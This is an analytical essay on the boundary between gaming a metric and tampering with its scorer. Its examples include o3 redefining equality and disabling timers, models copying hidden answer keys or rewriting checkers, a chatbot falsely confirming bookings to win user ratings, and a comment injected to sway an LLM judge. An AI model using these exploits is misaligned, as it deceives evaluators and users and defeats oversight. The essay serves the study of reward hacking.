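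The result of the rescoring test depends on what the record contains. An intact checker would report a match again if it received the whole object, including its code, but would reject the stored number alone. The test specifies output *values* for this reason, and on that reading the object fails, which points to tampering.

The other two tests point to gaming. o3's own notes describe a special type of object, which would affect only comparisons involving that object. METR's summary does mention overwriting the equality operation of a widely used library, which could affect other comparisons in the same process. The repair can be a corrected rule, with no need to move the checker, as in SOL-ExecBench, which accepts only ordinary tables of numbers as outputs and rejects modified types.

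Zhong and colleagues count redefining equality among the workarounds that technically obey an instruction not to modify the tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) treats it as a standard hack, along with changing the test settings and exiting with a success signal before any test runs. Under the definitions used here, the always-equal object is best classed as tampering with the scorer's execution, because the candidate's code ran in place of the comparison. This tampering is unusual because the candidate needed only permission to submit an answer, so locking the checker's files would not have stopped it.

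A similar object can also be used for gaming. Some SOL-ExecBench entries returned objects that did their calculation only when the checker compared them with the right answer. The checker made a real comparison and the answer was correct, but the calculation ran outside the timed period. With intact copies of the checker and timer, the answer would still pass and the work would still go untimed.

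### Outputs that act as programs

The always-equal object blurs the distinction between gaming and tampering because the scorer executes part of the output it is supposed to judge. Computer-security researchers call the general phenomenon a "weird machine." Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* recounts a talk that described advanced hacking as finding a hidden machine inside a target program and programming it through crafted inputs.

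*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) formally defines this idea. The programmer means to build a machine with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The actual program simulates that machine on a general-purpose computer, which has many more possible states. Some of the computer's states correspond to states of the intended machine, and others are brief steps between them. Dullien calls the rest *weird states*.

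Once an attacker gets the computer into a weird state, the program keeps applying its ordinary rules to a situation they were never meant for. Each further input acts as an instruction with unplanned effects. The resulting device is a *weird machine*, and an exploit is a program for it that breaks a security guarantee.

Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each made up of a password and a secret. Anyone who sends a password receives the matching secret, and the server deletes the pair. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who sends $n$ messages should obtain someone else's secret with probability at most

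$$\frac{n}{2^{32}}.$$

Dullien writes the server in two ways and lets the attacker flip one bit of its memory. One version keeps the pairs in a plain row of slots. He proves that flipping a bit gives no significant advantage against this version, because an attacker who can't flip bits could achieve as much with at most 10,000 extra messages.

The other version connects its entries with pointers, numbers that tell the program where to find the next entry. The attacker first adds and removes pairs to arrange the memory, then flips a bit that shifts a pointer by one cell. The server now treats one of the attacker's stored secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that secret, the server deletes what it treats as the matching entry, which overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends that number and receives the victim's secret. Apart from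 flipping the bit, the attacker sent only ordinary requests, and the server's code never changed.

Dullien writes that "sending input is the same thing as programming". Each side regards what it controls as the program and everything else as data. To the organisers of a contest, an entry's output is data for their checker, while to the entrant it is a series of instructions that the checker's code carries out. This makes little difference while the checker stays in states its designer planned for, as when a lookup program gives it memorised answers. A crafted output that puts the checker into a weird state is submitted in the same way as those answers, so it starts like gaming, but it becomes tampering with execution because it makes the checker compute something else.

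The rescoring test can fail here because an exact copy of the checker has the same flaw, so the same output could take over the copy too. A separately written checker that follows the same rule is a better test. Dullien's two servers similarly do the same job but react differently to a flipped bit.

Redefining equality doesn't require a bug. If the designer intended a checker that compares tables of numbers, then a checker holding an object with its own code is in a state the intended machine doesn't have. If the designer meant to accept any object the language allows, the state is legitimate and the rule was carelessly written. Dullien makes the same point about software in general, that nobody can define a flaw without saying what the flawless version would be.

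### Text addressed to a judge

When a program can't easily check the work, organisers may use a language model as the judge. SOL-ExecBench uses one to check submitted code for signs of cheating. Suppose an entry contains a comment telling the judge that the code has already passed review and deserves full marks, and the judge complies.

All three tests suggest gaming. An intact copy of the judge would probably comply with the comment too. Other entries keep their scores if the judge starts afresh each time, but if it reads many entries in one conversation, the comment may influence its later verdicts. The remedy is a judge that ignores such comments. Isolation wouldn't help, because the judge has to read the text to score it.

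Even so, the comment resembles the always-equal object. With that object, the organisers can keep the numbers and discard the code, but they can't divide text this way because the judge receives its instructions and the candidate's answer in the same form. Dullien's method helps little either, since nobody has listed the states a language model is supposed to be in.

The classification then depends on what the scorer includes. If the scorer is only the trained model, the entry gamed it, because the model ran unaltered. If the scorer also includes the organisers' grading instructions, a comment that makes the judge follow different instructions is tampering, because it replaces part of the scorer for one run. A false but convincing argument is gaming on either view, since the judge still applies the organisers' instructions, but badly. METR expects that training on a judge's scores would reward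 this sort of persuasion.

An entry can also leave the judge intact but hide information the judge needs. Some SOL-ExecBench submissions stored ready-made machine code as a text string and loaded it at run time, which let it bypass any review of the source code.

### Persuading a rater or changing what she values

The text that human scorers judge may also change them in ways that last beyond one rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

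In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users describe a temptation, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage the users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

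Everitt and colleagues called manipulating users in this way *feedback tampering*. Williams and colleagues called it *feedback gaming* because they think "tampering" suits deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in the user's preferences or values, whereas their chatbot exploited existing weaknesses in the users' ratings. They concede that one could also describe this behavior mathematically as a change to the user's reward function.

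The three tests mostly support their choice. A copy of the traveller from before the conversation would also give a thumbs up if she read the same false confirmation. The lie doesn't affect how the traveller rates other assistants, and showing her the error message would correct her rating. If an assistant had instead gradually persuaded her to care less about honesty, her earlier self might object to conversations she now rates highly. Her new values would also affect her ratings of every other assistant, and more information about a booking wouldn't restore her old values. The developer would need ratings from people the assistant hadn't influenced.

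The experiment also produced a case between gaming and tampering. Williams and colleagues had another language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Unlike the lie, this question may weaken the user's wish to travel. Raising a doubt about the weather is far from changing someone's values, but this kind of influence comes in degrees, and there is no obvious threshold between misleading a rater and changing her.

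Williams and colleagues suspect that paid raters and language models that give feedback are open to similar strategies. But the model usually has little information about a paid rater, so it would have to rely on tricks that work on most people.

### A copied answer key

Some exploits fit neither definition. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They sorted the cheating they found into *grader gaming*, where a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, and *solution contamination*, where it finds information that improperly reveals the solution.

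In one set of hacking puzzles, models had to extract a secret string from a computer system. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 solved a few of them by finding the string in walkthroughs posted online. CAISI had also accidentally left one of the strings in a configuration file, and agents found it. In another set of tasks, models had to fix old bugs in real software. Twice, o3 looked up a newer version of the software and read how someone else had fixed the bug. More recently, *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (2026) reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden test answers during tests in June 2026.

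A copied answer passes the rescoring test because it is correct, and other candidates' scores don't change. A better rule for judging answers can't fix the problem, because any rule that accepts the right answer will also accept a copy of it, so the organisers have to hide the answer key instead. Applied mechanically, the rescoring test therefore points to gaming and the repair test to tampering.

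Copying from the answer key is neither gaming nor tampering. In gaming, the scorer scores its input incorrectly, but here it correctly accepted the answer. In tampering, the candidate changes something, but here it only read the key. Making the key read-only would stop a candidate from replacing it but not from copying it. The error comes afterwards, when people conclude from the score that the model could have found the answer by itself. Hamin and Edelman's definition of cheating includes this case because it covers any exploited gap between what a test should measure and how it works in practice.

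How much harm copying does depends on what the score is for. A copied bug fix still fixes the bug, so a company that only wanted working software might be happy with it. In METR's kernel task, by contrast, o3's program searched the scoring system's memory for the answer that system had already calculated, and returned it. The result was correct, but outside the test there would be no answer to find. The program also used the disabled timer command, so it both copied the answer and tampered with the timing.

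### Covered sensors and where the scorer ends

The tests differ on where the record should begin when a sensor is covered. Suppose a photograph of a tidy room hangs in front of a cleaning robot's camera while the room itself is messy. An intact copy of the reward function would give full marks to the camera's image, but not to a record of the room.

Spillover depends on who uses the camera. A photograph placed in front of a shared camera also helps the next robot, while one taped to a robot's own lens helps only that robot. The repair test doesn't settle the case either, because the designer could fix the problem in two ways. One is to install a second camera out of the robot's reach. The other, as Everitt and colleagues show, is to keep the camera and make the reward depend on everything the robot has done so far. In their gridworld with fake diamonds, such a rule could reward the robot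 only if it takes one step up, one step to the right, and stops. They acknowledge that a designer who could write this rule could more easily program the robot directly.

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, objects that such classifications depend on the observer. He imagines an AI that earns reward when a human tester presses a button to approve of its behavior. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading. But suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the AI's developers want him to press the button and leave. The developers would then have no objection to the same behavior.

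This example shows that "undeserved" has no meaning until someone says what the score is for, which is as true of gaming as of tampering. Armstrong's later post, *Defining AI wireheading*, is more directly about the boundary between the two. In it, an AI earns reward for raising air pressure. It could set every barometer to a high reading, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong counts both as wireheading because the AI manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" instead of the atmosphere. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a terrible way to raise the pressure, but it wouldn't be wireheading.

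Armstrong then lets the domes grow until they merge into one dome around the planet. As they grow, the AI goes from manipulating the measurement to changing what is being measured, but no particular size of dome marks the change. One commenter replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. This may make the doubtful cases rare, but it gives no way to classify them.

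CAISI recorded a more ordinary case in which OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a program with a failing internal check and disabled the check. This was gaming, because the model was supposed to edit that program. Other models disabled checks in the test files. This was attempted tampering, and it failed because the scoring system restores those files before grading. The two kinds of edit could look identical, and they differ only in whether the designer made the edited file part of the program or part of the tests. A destructive act can also be gaming rather than tampering. In a security task, GPT-4o flooded a server with random data until it stopped responding, instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. This was gaming because the server was the target and the scorer, which checked only whether the server had stopped responding, worked as written.

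Armstrong is right that nothing in the physics of a barometer or the text of a program fixes the boundary. For practical purposes, though, the designer's own boundary is enough. Once designers decide which components a rule relies on, they can tell whether to rewrite the rule or protect a component.

Rules about what agents may do have to be specific to be useful. An agent told "Do not modify the tests" could still return an object that redefines equality, which a rule that outputs must be plain numbers would exclude. Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators put clear rules in the task prompt and agree on what agents may do in each benchmark. CAISI allowed internet access in its bug-fixing tests so that agents could install the software they needed, but o3 also used it to read later versions of the code.

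Some cases are hard to classify even when the rules are clear. In one programming task, METR often saw o3 write code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but acknowledged that trying to read a nonexistent answer key may not be cheating. It excluded another task, in which models had used forbidden operations, because it couldn't tell whether they had broken the rule to get a higher score or had forgotten it.

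## The argument that blind search rarely tampers and informed search can

The argument for the asymmetry claim has four premises:

1. Most random changes alter a candidate's output, not the machinery that scores it.
2. Tampering usually takes several correct steps, and some of them earn nothing until the others are in place.
3. Blind search follows only the scores it receives.
4. A model of the scoring process can supply the missing steps without any scores.

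If the first three premises are true, blind search will usually find a way to game a metric long before it finds a way to tamper with it. If the fourth is true, informed search doesn't have this limitation. Each premise has exceptions, and some are large enough to reverse the conclusion.

### Premise 1: most random changes alter the output

A search can tamper with a metric only if the things it varies can affect how the metric is computed. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures to fool neural networks that classify images. Each candidate was a grid of pixel values, scored by the network's confidence that it showed, say, a handwritten 3. The algorithm changed some pixels at random and kept any picture that raised the confidence. In fewer than 50 generations it produced pictures that looked like static to people, but a digit-reading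 network classified them as digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence. This search gamed the network but had practically no way to tamper with it, since changing a pixel doesn't change the network's weights or the stored score.

Programs can do more damage than pictures. A random edit to a program usually breaks it or changes its answer, but it can also introduce an instruction that deletes files or overwrites memory. How often a random edit affects the scorer therefore depends on how the candidates are written.

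Nguyen and colleagues' results on a harder task, with 1,000 categories of photographs, show how much the form of the candidates can matter. When the algorithm changed individual pixels, the classifier's median confidence was only about 22 percent after 20,000 generations. When each candidate was instead a small network that drew the picture, one mutation could change a whole pattern, and the median reached 88 percent after 5,000 generations. The mutations were random in both cases. Similarly, blind search might almost never tamper when its candidates are lists of numbers, but might tamper often when a single edit can insert an instruction that deletes a file.

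The main objection to the premise is that a search has no information about where its output is supposed to end and the scoring process begins. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behavior in AI systems and concludes that optimization is not confined to the nominal boundaries of a task. The cases include an evolved circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating its own signal, and game-playing agents that left the area where they had control so that the game's built-in AI would fight for them.

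The premise is about how often blind search tampers, and surprising anecdotes can't show that. Neither of these cases involved tampering, either, because the circuit and the agents got help from outside the intended task but left the scorer unaltered. The cases do show that a designer can't rely on a boundary that exists only in the task description.

### Premise 2: tampering takes several steps, and some earn nothing

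In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, neither flipping the rock parameter nor pushing in the rocks increases the reward by itself. Altering a timer may take more steps, since an entry has to find the timing function, get permission to overwrite it, and install a replacement that still returns a believable time.

Suppose that one way of tampering takes six steps, with 20 options at each step and only one of them correct. These numbers, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative and do not come from a real scoring process. A candidate that chooses at random every time gets all six steps right with probability

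$$\left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{64{,}000{,}000},$$

so a blind search needs about 64 million trials on average.

If every correct step raised the score, a search that worked on one step at a time could keep each correct step while it varied the next. It would need about 20 trials per step, or about 120 in total. A search that changed a randomly chosen step in each trial and rejected changes that lowered the score would still need only about 294 trials.

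In intermediate cases, the number of trials depends on how many steps the search must get right before the score rises. If the score rises only after each correct pair of steps, the search needs about 400 trials per pair, or 1,200 in total. If it rises only after each correct group of three, the total is about 16,000. A long sequence can therefore be easy to find if it has no long stretch without a rise in the score.

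One objection is that tampering may take only one step. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on programming problems with incorrect tests. One available hack was a single line that ended the program with a success code before any test ran. The researchers gave the model hints about the hacks in its instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how soon blind search would find that line. But a random edit could insert it if the programming language has a simple command for it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that random edits in a program-repair system produced a program that deleted the files of correct answers.

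There may also be many ways to tamper with the same process. If 1,000 different six-step sequences would work, random search hits one about once in 64,000 attempts instead of once in 64 million. Designers who count only the sequence they have thought of will underestimate the risk.

### Premise 3: blind search follows only the scores it receives

Evolution experiments have tested how much unrewarded steps slow a blind search. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) evolved small computer programs that copied themselves with random errors. Programs that performed certain logic operations on pairs of 32-bit numbers earned extra energy, which let them run and reproduce faster. The hardest operation was marking every position where two numbers had the same bit. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions, each chosen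 from a set of 26.

When eight simpler operations also earned energy, 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest one. When only the hardest one earned energy, none of 50 populations evolved it, although they tried more programs on average (21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million). The operation was a legitimate task, but a blind search would have the same difficulty finding a tampering sequence whose early steps earn nothing.

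However, Lenski and colleagues also found that evolution sometimes went through changes that lowered fitness. They traced one successful lineage through the 111 genetic changes that led to the hardest operation. Of these changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The last change before the operation appeared destroyed a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that change, the new operation stopped working. Two of the other 22 successful lineages also depended on a harmful change that occurred just before the operation appeared.

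Blind search can therefore get through steps that earn no reward, or even a penalty. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) works out when this is likely. In its model, a population can either take a single mutation that helps immediately or reach a better result through two mutations, the first of which is useless or harmful.

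Medium-sized populations are the most likely to take the immediate gain. In a small population, a harmful mutation can spread to everyone by luck. In a large one, enough individuals carry the first mutation that one of them may acquire the second before the first dies out. Suppose the first mutation is harmless, the second occurs once in a million copies, and the pair gives a 1 percent advantage. By Ochs and Desai's formula, an individual with the first mutation has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of founding a line that eventually acquires the second and survives. Each descendant is another chance for the second mutation to occur, so if the individual had only one descendant in which it could occur, the chance would be about 1 in 50 million.

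The figure of 64 million trials is calculated as if every trial started afresh, so it overstates the difficulty for a search that keeps useless variants. Some methods, such as the *novelty search* that Dharna and colleagues describe, keep them on purpose. Novelty search rewards candidates for doing something new, whether or not it helps with the task, so a useless first step towards tampering could survive. The premise fits best when the optimizer discards every candidate that fails to improve.

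### Premise 4: a model of the scoring process can replace the missing scores

An optimizer that has read the judging program doesn't have to discover the name of the timing function by trial and error. Suppose such knowledge raises the chance of getting each of the six steps right from 1/20 to 1/2. Then

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{64},$$

and one trial in 64 succeeds, even if no partial attempt earns anything. The knowledge can have gaps. If it helps with five steps and the optimizer has to guess the sixth, one trial in 640 still succeeds.

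Everitt and colleagues ask whether a reinforcement-learning agent could find ways to tamper with its reward function, and answer "In principle, yes." They argue that people can see how such exploits would raise the reward, so there is no fundamental reason an advanced learning system couldn't find them too. They thought the agents of their day mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously.

A model may have the information it needs to tamper and still not use it, though. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine several numbers to reach a target. The models saw two files, one with the puzzle and one with the code that checked the answer, and could rewrite both. Yet when the researchers trained eight models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them whenever the check passed, only two learned to cheat, while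 the other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then gave those six preliminary training on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2 percent of the solutions cheated. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but most soon learned to. Two ended up cheating more than 96 percent of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 hardly cheated at all. In another experiment with three small models, cheating began sooner when a larger share of the examples cheated.

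Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model sometimes produces. A model that has read the checking code but almost never proposes changing it is very unlikely to tamper in any one trial, and its training may end before it tries. The few cheating examples probably raised that chance. The calculation therefore depends on how often an optimizer proposes the steps needed to tamper, and knowledge raises that rate only if the optimizer uses it.

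Khalifa and colleagues looked more closely at two of the models that cheated. The one that had seen cheating examples replaced the check with one that always passed, while the one that had learned from reinforcement alone changed the target number to match a sum it could do. Changing the target is also tampering, because the check relies on it, but it took only a small edit to a file the model had to edit anyway. This is weak evidence that training without cheating examples finds the nearest exploit first, because it comes from only two models, which also differ in size.

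Everitt and colleagues caution that competence can precede comprehension, which suggests a different objection, that an optimizer may not need a model of the scorer. In Lenski and colleagues' experiment, random copying errors produced a program in which 35 instructions had to work together, though nothing in the experiment understood logic.

Knowledge can lead an agent to an exploit even when it isn't knowledge about the scorer, as an agent for the dungeon game *NetHack* shows. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Its designers had used a language model's judgments of what looked like progress to train a second reward, which encouraged the agent to explore. Dharna and colleagues describe how the agent stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mold, and began to hallucinate. Hallucination makes every monster on the screen keep changing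 its appearance. When a neighbouring monster happened to look like the Oracle, the scorer recorded a success.

This amounts to input tampering, since the agent falsified what the scorer read and left the scorer itself unaltered. Earlier algorithms had missed the exploit, and the agent's designers suspected that the language model's guidance had led the agent to rarer parts of the game. If so, knowledge of the game was enough, and the agent needed no model of how the scorer recognised the Oracle. The premise is therefore plausible if it means that a model of the scoring process can be sufficient for tampering, but not if it means that one is necessary.

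### Which kind of exploit comes first

The two kinds of exploit compete, because an optimizer that finds one may never need the other. Let $p_g$ be the chance that a trial finds a way to game the metric, and $p_t$ the chance that it finds a way to tamper. Suppose that trials are independent and that no trial finds both. The first exploit is tampering on trial $n$ if the previous $n-1$ trials found nothing, so the total chance that tampering comes first is

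$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-p_g-p_t)^{n-1}\,p_t = \frac{p_t}{p_g+p_t}.$$

Ochs and Desai get a similar ratio for the competition between their two kinds of mutation, with a correction for the time each takes to become established.

Suppose one trial in 10,000 finds a way to game the metric. For the blind search, with $p_t$ at 1 in 64 million, about 1 in 6,400 first exploits is tampering. For the informed search, with $p_t$ at 1 in 64, about 99 percent are.

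These figures depend heavily on the number of steps. The table keeps the other assumptions the same, with no reward for partial progress.

| Steps needed to tamper | Average number of blind trials | Share of first exploits that are tampering, blind search | Same share, informed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 400 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 56% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 160,000 | 6% | 99.8% |
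| 6 | 64 million | 0.02% | 99.4% |

When tampering takes one or two steps, blind search almost always finds it before it finds a way to game the metric. The asymmetry appears only from about four steps on, where tampering becomes much rarer than gaming for blind search but not for informed search. This threshold depends on how easy the metric is to game. If one trial in ten found a way to game it, blind search would find gaming first about two times in three, even when tampering took a single step.

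Knowledge can also help an optimizer find ways to game the metric. The 99 percent figure assumes that this knowledge helps only with tampering. If it also raised the chance of gaming to one trial in ten, tampering would come first only about 14 percent of the time, though informed search would still be far more likely than blind search to tamper.

The formula covers only the first exploit, and a large search may find many. A billion blind trials would find about 100,000 gaming exploits and hit the six-step sequence about 16 times. A search of that size was already feasible in the early 2000s, when the 50 populations that Lenski and colleagues rewarded only for the hardest operation tried about a billion programs in total on a computer cluster. None of them found the operation, because it takes far more than six correct instructions. Trying more candidates helps a blind search find short sequences,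 but soon stops helping as the sequences get longer.

Whether an optimizer goes on from gaming to tampering depends on the scores each can earn. If a gaming exploit already earns the highest possible score, tampering can't improve on it, so the optimizer is under no pressure to look further. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes the related point that an agent with an easy hack "won't be inclined to stop". If the score has no ceiling, tampering may still score higher. A program that looks up memorised answers takes some time to run, but an altered stopwatch can show any time, so a search that continued after finding the lookup program could end with the altered stopwatch.

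### Knowing the rule and knowing how it runs

An optimizer's "model of the scoring process" can be a model of the *rule*, which lets it predict the score of any input, or of the *implementation*, meaning the files, functions and permissions that produce the score. A model of the rule helps the optimizer game the metric, but tampering usually requires a model of the implementation.

*Adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that make a classifier misjudge them, show how far an optimizer can get with the rule alone. For instance, a network may label a slightly altered picture of a dog as a ship. An attacker who has the whole network can calculate its *gradient*, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect the network's confidence in a chosen label. The attacker then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises that confidence, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues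 used a similar method without starting from a real picture, and produced unrecognisable images that fooled the network, as their evolutionary search did.

An optimizer can know a rule completely and still only game it. An attacker with a network's gradient has this knowledge, so its search is clearly informed. But the attacker is gaming the network, because the network runs unaltered and gives the wrong output for the input it receives. Leike and colleagues likewise list adversarial inputs as a possible source of reward gaming.

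A blind search can also work out much of a rule from scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked a photograph classifier without access to its gradient. They added random noise to a picture, subtracted the same noise from another copy, and compared the classifier's confidence scores for the two. They averaged many such comparisons to estimate the gradient, then used the estimate in place of the true gradient. The attack succeeded on 99.2 percent of 1,000 pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries.

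When the network returned only its top label and no confidence score, the attack still worked on 90 percent of 100 pictures but needed a median of 2.7 million queries. Ilyas and colleagues had to construct a graded score from yes-or-no answers by adding noise to a picture and measuring how often the network still gave the desired label. They also started from a picture that already had this label and gradually changed it towards the one they wanted to disguise. A blind search for a tampering exploit can't start this way, because it would need an exploit that already works.

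*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats blind and informed search as ends of a spectrum. An attacker with no access to the network starts with a few queries, and one with unlimited queries eventually learns the classifying function exactly. So for gaming, blind and informed search differ mostly in the number of queries they need.

No such spectrum leads to tampering. Two copies of the same network, one on a locked server and the other in a file that the attacker can overwrite, give the same answer to every picture, so the attacker can't tell from ordinary queries which copy it could alter. It can learn about the implementation from scores only if the implementation affects them, for example if an unusual input makes the program crash. But an attacker who knows where the file is can replace it without understanding how the network classifies pictures.

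An optimizer often gets both kinds of knowledge from the same place. The test file in *Countdown-Code* contained both the rule for a correct answer and the function that a model could replace. But the two kinds are still distinct. The always-equal object in METR's test exploited the checker's implementation, and another checker could apply the same rule and reject the object.

### Access

Tampering also requires access to the scoring process. If none of an optimizer's available actions can affect that process, $p_t$ is zero no matter how much information the optimizer has. An attacker who has all the weights of a network on a locked server can compute adversarial examples but can't change the weights on the server.

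A system that acts in the physical world is hard to isolate completely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that no implementation of an objective function can be perfectly faithful, because some sequences of actions would physically replace it. Such a system's access to the implementation depends on how many steps the sequence takes and how likely the optimizer is to get each one right.

A barrier that can be bypassed therefore protects much better against blind search than against informed search. With the illustrative numbers, a barrier that adds three steps makes a blind search 8,000 times less likely to tamper on each trial, but an informed search only 8 times less likely.

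## What evolutionary search has found, with random and with informed mutations

Researchers evolved programs, robots and simulated animals by random mutation decades before language models could write code. Lehman and colleagues gathered first-hand accounts of what went wrong in these experiments. Nearly all the undeserved scores they describe came from gaming the metric. The clearest exception is a program that deleted the answers it was meant to reproduce.

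### Random mutations and unaltered scorers

In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated animals that could walk, building them from connected blocks. He scored each one by its average speed over the ground during its ten-second simulated lifetime. The best-scoring creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking, and some turned somersaults to keep moving. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before rewarding motion. This was gaming the metric, because the simulator measured speed correctly but the rule rewarded falling as much as walking.

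Changing a metric to close one loophole can open another. Peter Krcah was breeding creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores went up almost tenfold, but these creatures still weren't jumping. Each was a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air.

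Other searches exploited errors in a simulator or a game. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number representing it was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated no stress on the aircraft or its pilot, which earned a perfect score. Another search, playing the arcade game Q\*bert, found a sequence of moves after which the game failed to advance to the next level and kept awarding points. The best published score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

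An intact copy of either program would make the same mistake, so by the rescoring test both searches gamed the metric. They look more like hacking than Sims's falling creatures do, because they pushed a program into a state its developers hadn't planned for. But they only benefited from the wrong number the program produced, and didn't make it run instructions they supplied, as the always-equal object did.

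A simulator of soft-bodied robots, by Nick Cheney and colleagues, produced a case nearer the boundary between gaming and tampering. To save computing time, the simulator used coarser time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Some creatures evolved to have so few cells, and therefore such coarse steps, that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this with a strong upward force, which made the creatures vibrate quickly across the floor. The creatures had made the measurement less accurate, which resembles tampering, but the simulator was still following its own rule for choosing the time step, so this was also gaming.

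Crashing another program can also win points. For a class at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, could choose squares very far away. When it opened with such a move, its opponents enlarged their boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. Like GPT-4o's flooding of a server in CAISI's tests, this was gaming because the entry's task was to beat its opponents and the forfeit rule worked as written. If the instructors had used a fixed set of opponents purely to measure skill, crashing them would be closer to tampering.

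Blind search could reach all these exploits easily. A far-off move requires only one large number, and a creature that falls a little further scores a little more. Random mutation also tends to find the most common kind of solution. When Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, some spun their way there instead of steering, because far more combinations of settings produce spinning.

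Blind search can fit its candidates closely to a test, as an experiment by Charles Ofria shows. He was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

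Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same range as the normal ones. The programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster than its ancestors in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

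Random copying errors and the elimination rule were enough to produce these programs, though people might describe them as hiding their ability from an examiner. Any mutant that happened to respond to the fixed inputs survived the test, so selection favored each step. This was still gaming, because the test correctly measured what each mutant did and the programs adapted to the scorer's rule without changing its implementation.

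### Files that a random edit could delete

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. Given a faulty program and a set of tests, it edits the program at random and favors versions that pass more tests. In two projects, it gamed the metric. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. Another project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

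Another experiment kept the correct outputs in text files and scored each program by how closely its output matched them. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly broken. One of them had deleted the files, and because the test function then had nothing to compare, it gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

This was tampering, because the program changed the data that the scorer relied on. An intact copy of the scorer would have rejected the broken programs, and the deletion also changed other candidates' scores. The repair test is less decisive, because treating a missing file as a failure would have removed the reward, but only write protection would have prevented the damage.

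Random edits could reach this exploit for several reasons. The candidates were programs that ran with permission to change the scorer's files, so an edit could make one of them delete those files. Deletion took a single step, with no preparation and no need to supply false answers. The test function also gave full marks when the files were missing. If it had given zero, deletion would have reduced every score to zero, and selection would not have favored it.

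The shared files also made tampering easier in a way that the earlier step-count calculation leaves out. A gaming exploit helps only the program that contains it and that program's descendants, so it has to survive and spread. The deletion had to happen only once. Until someone restored the files, every later program would get a perfect score whether or not it contained the deleting instruction. Suppose that one random edit in 50,000 deletes the files, and that an experiment tries 100,000 programs. The chance of at least one deletion is

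$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.86.$$

An event that is very rare for a single candidate can therefore be likely over a whole experiment.

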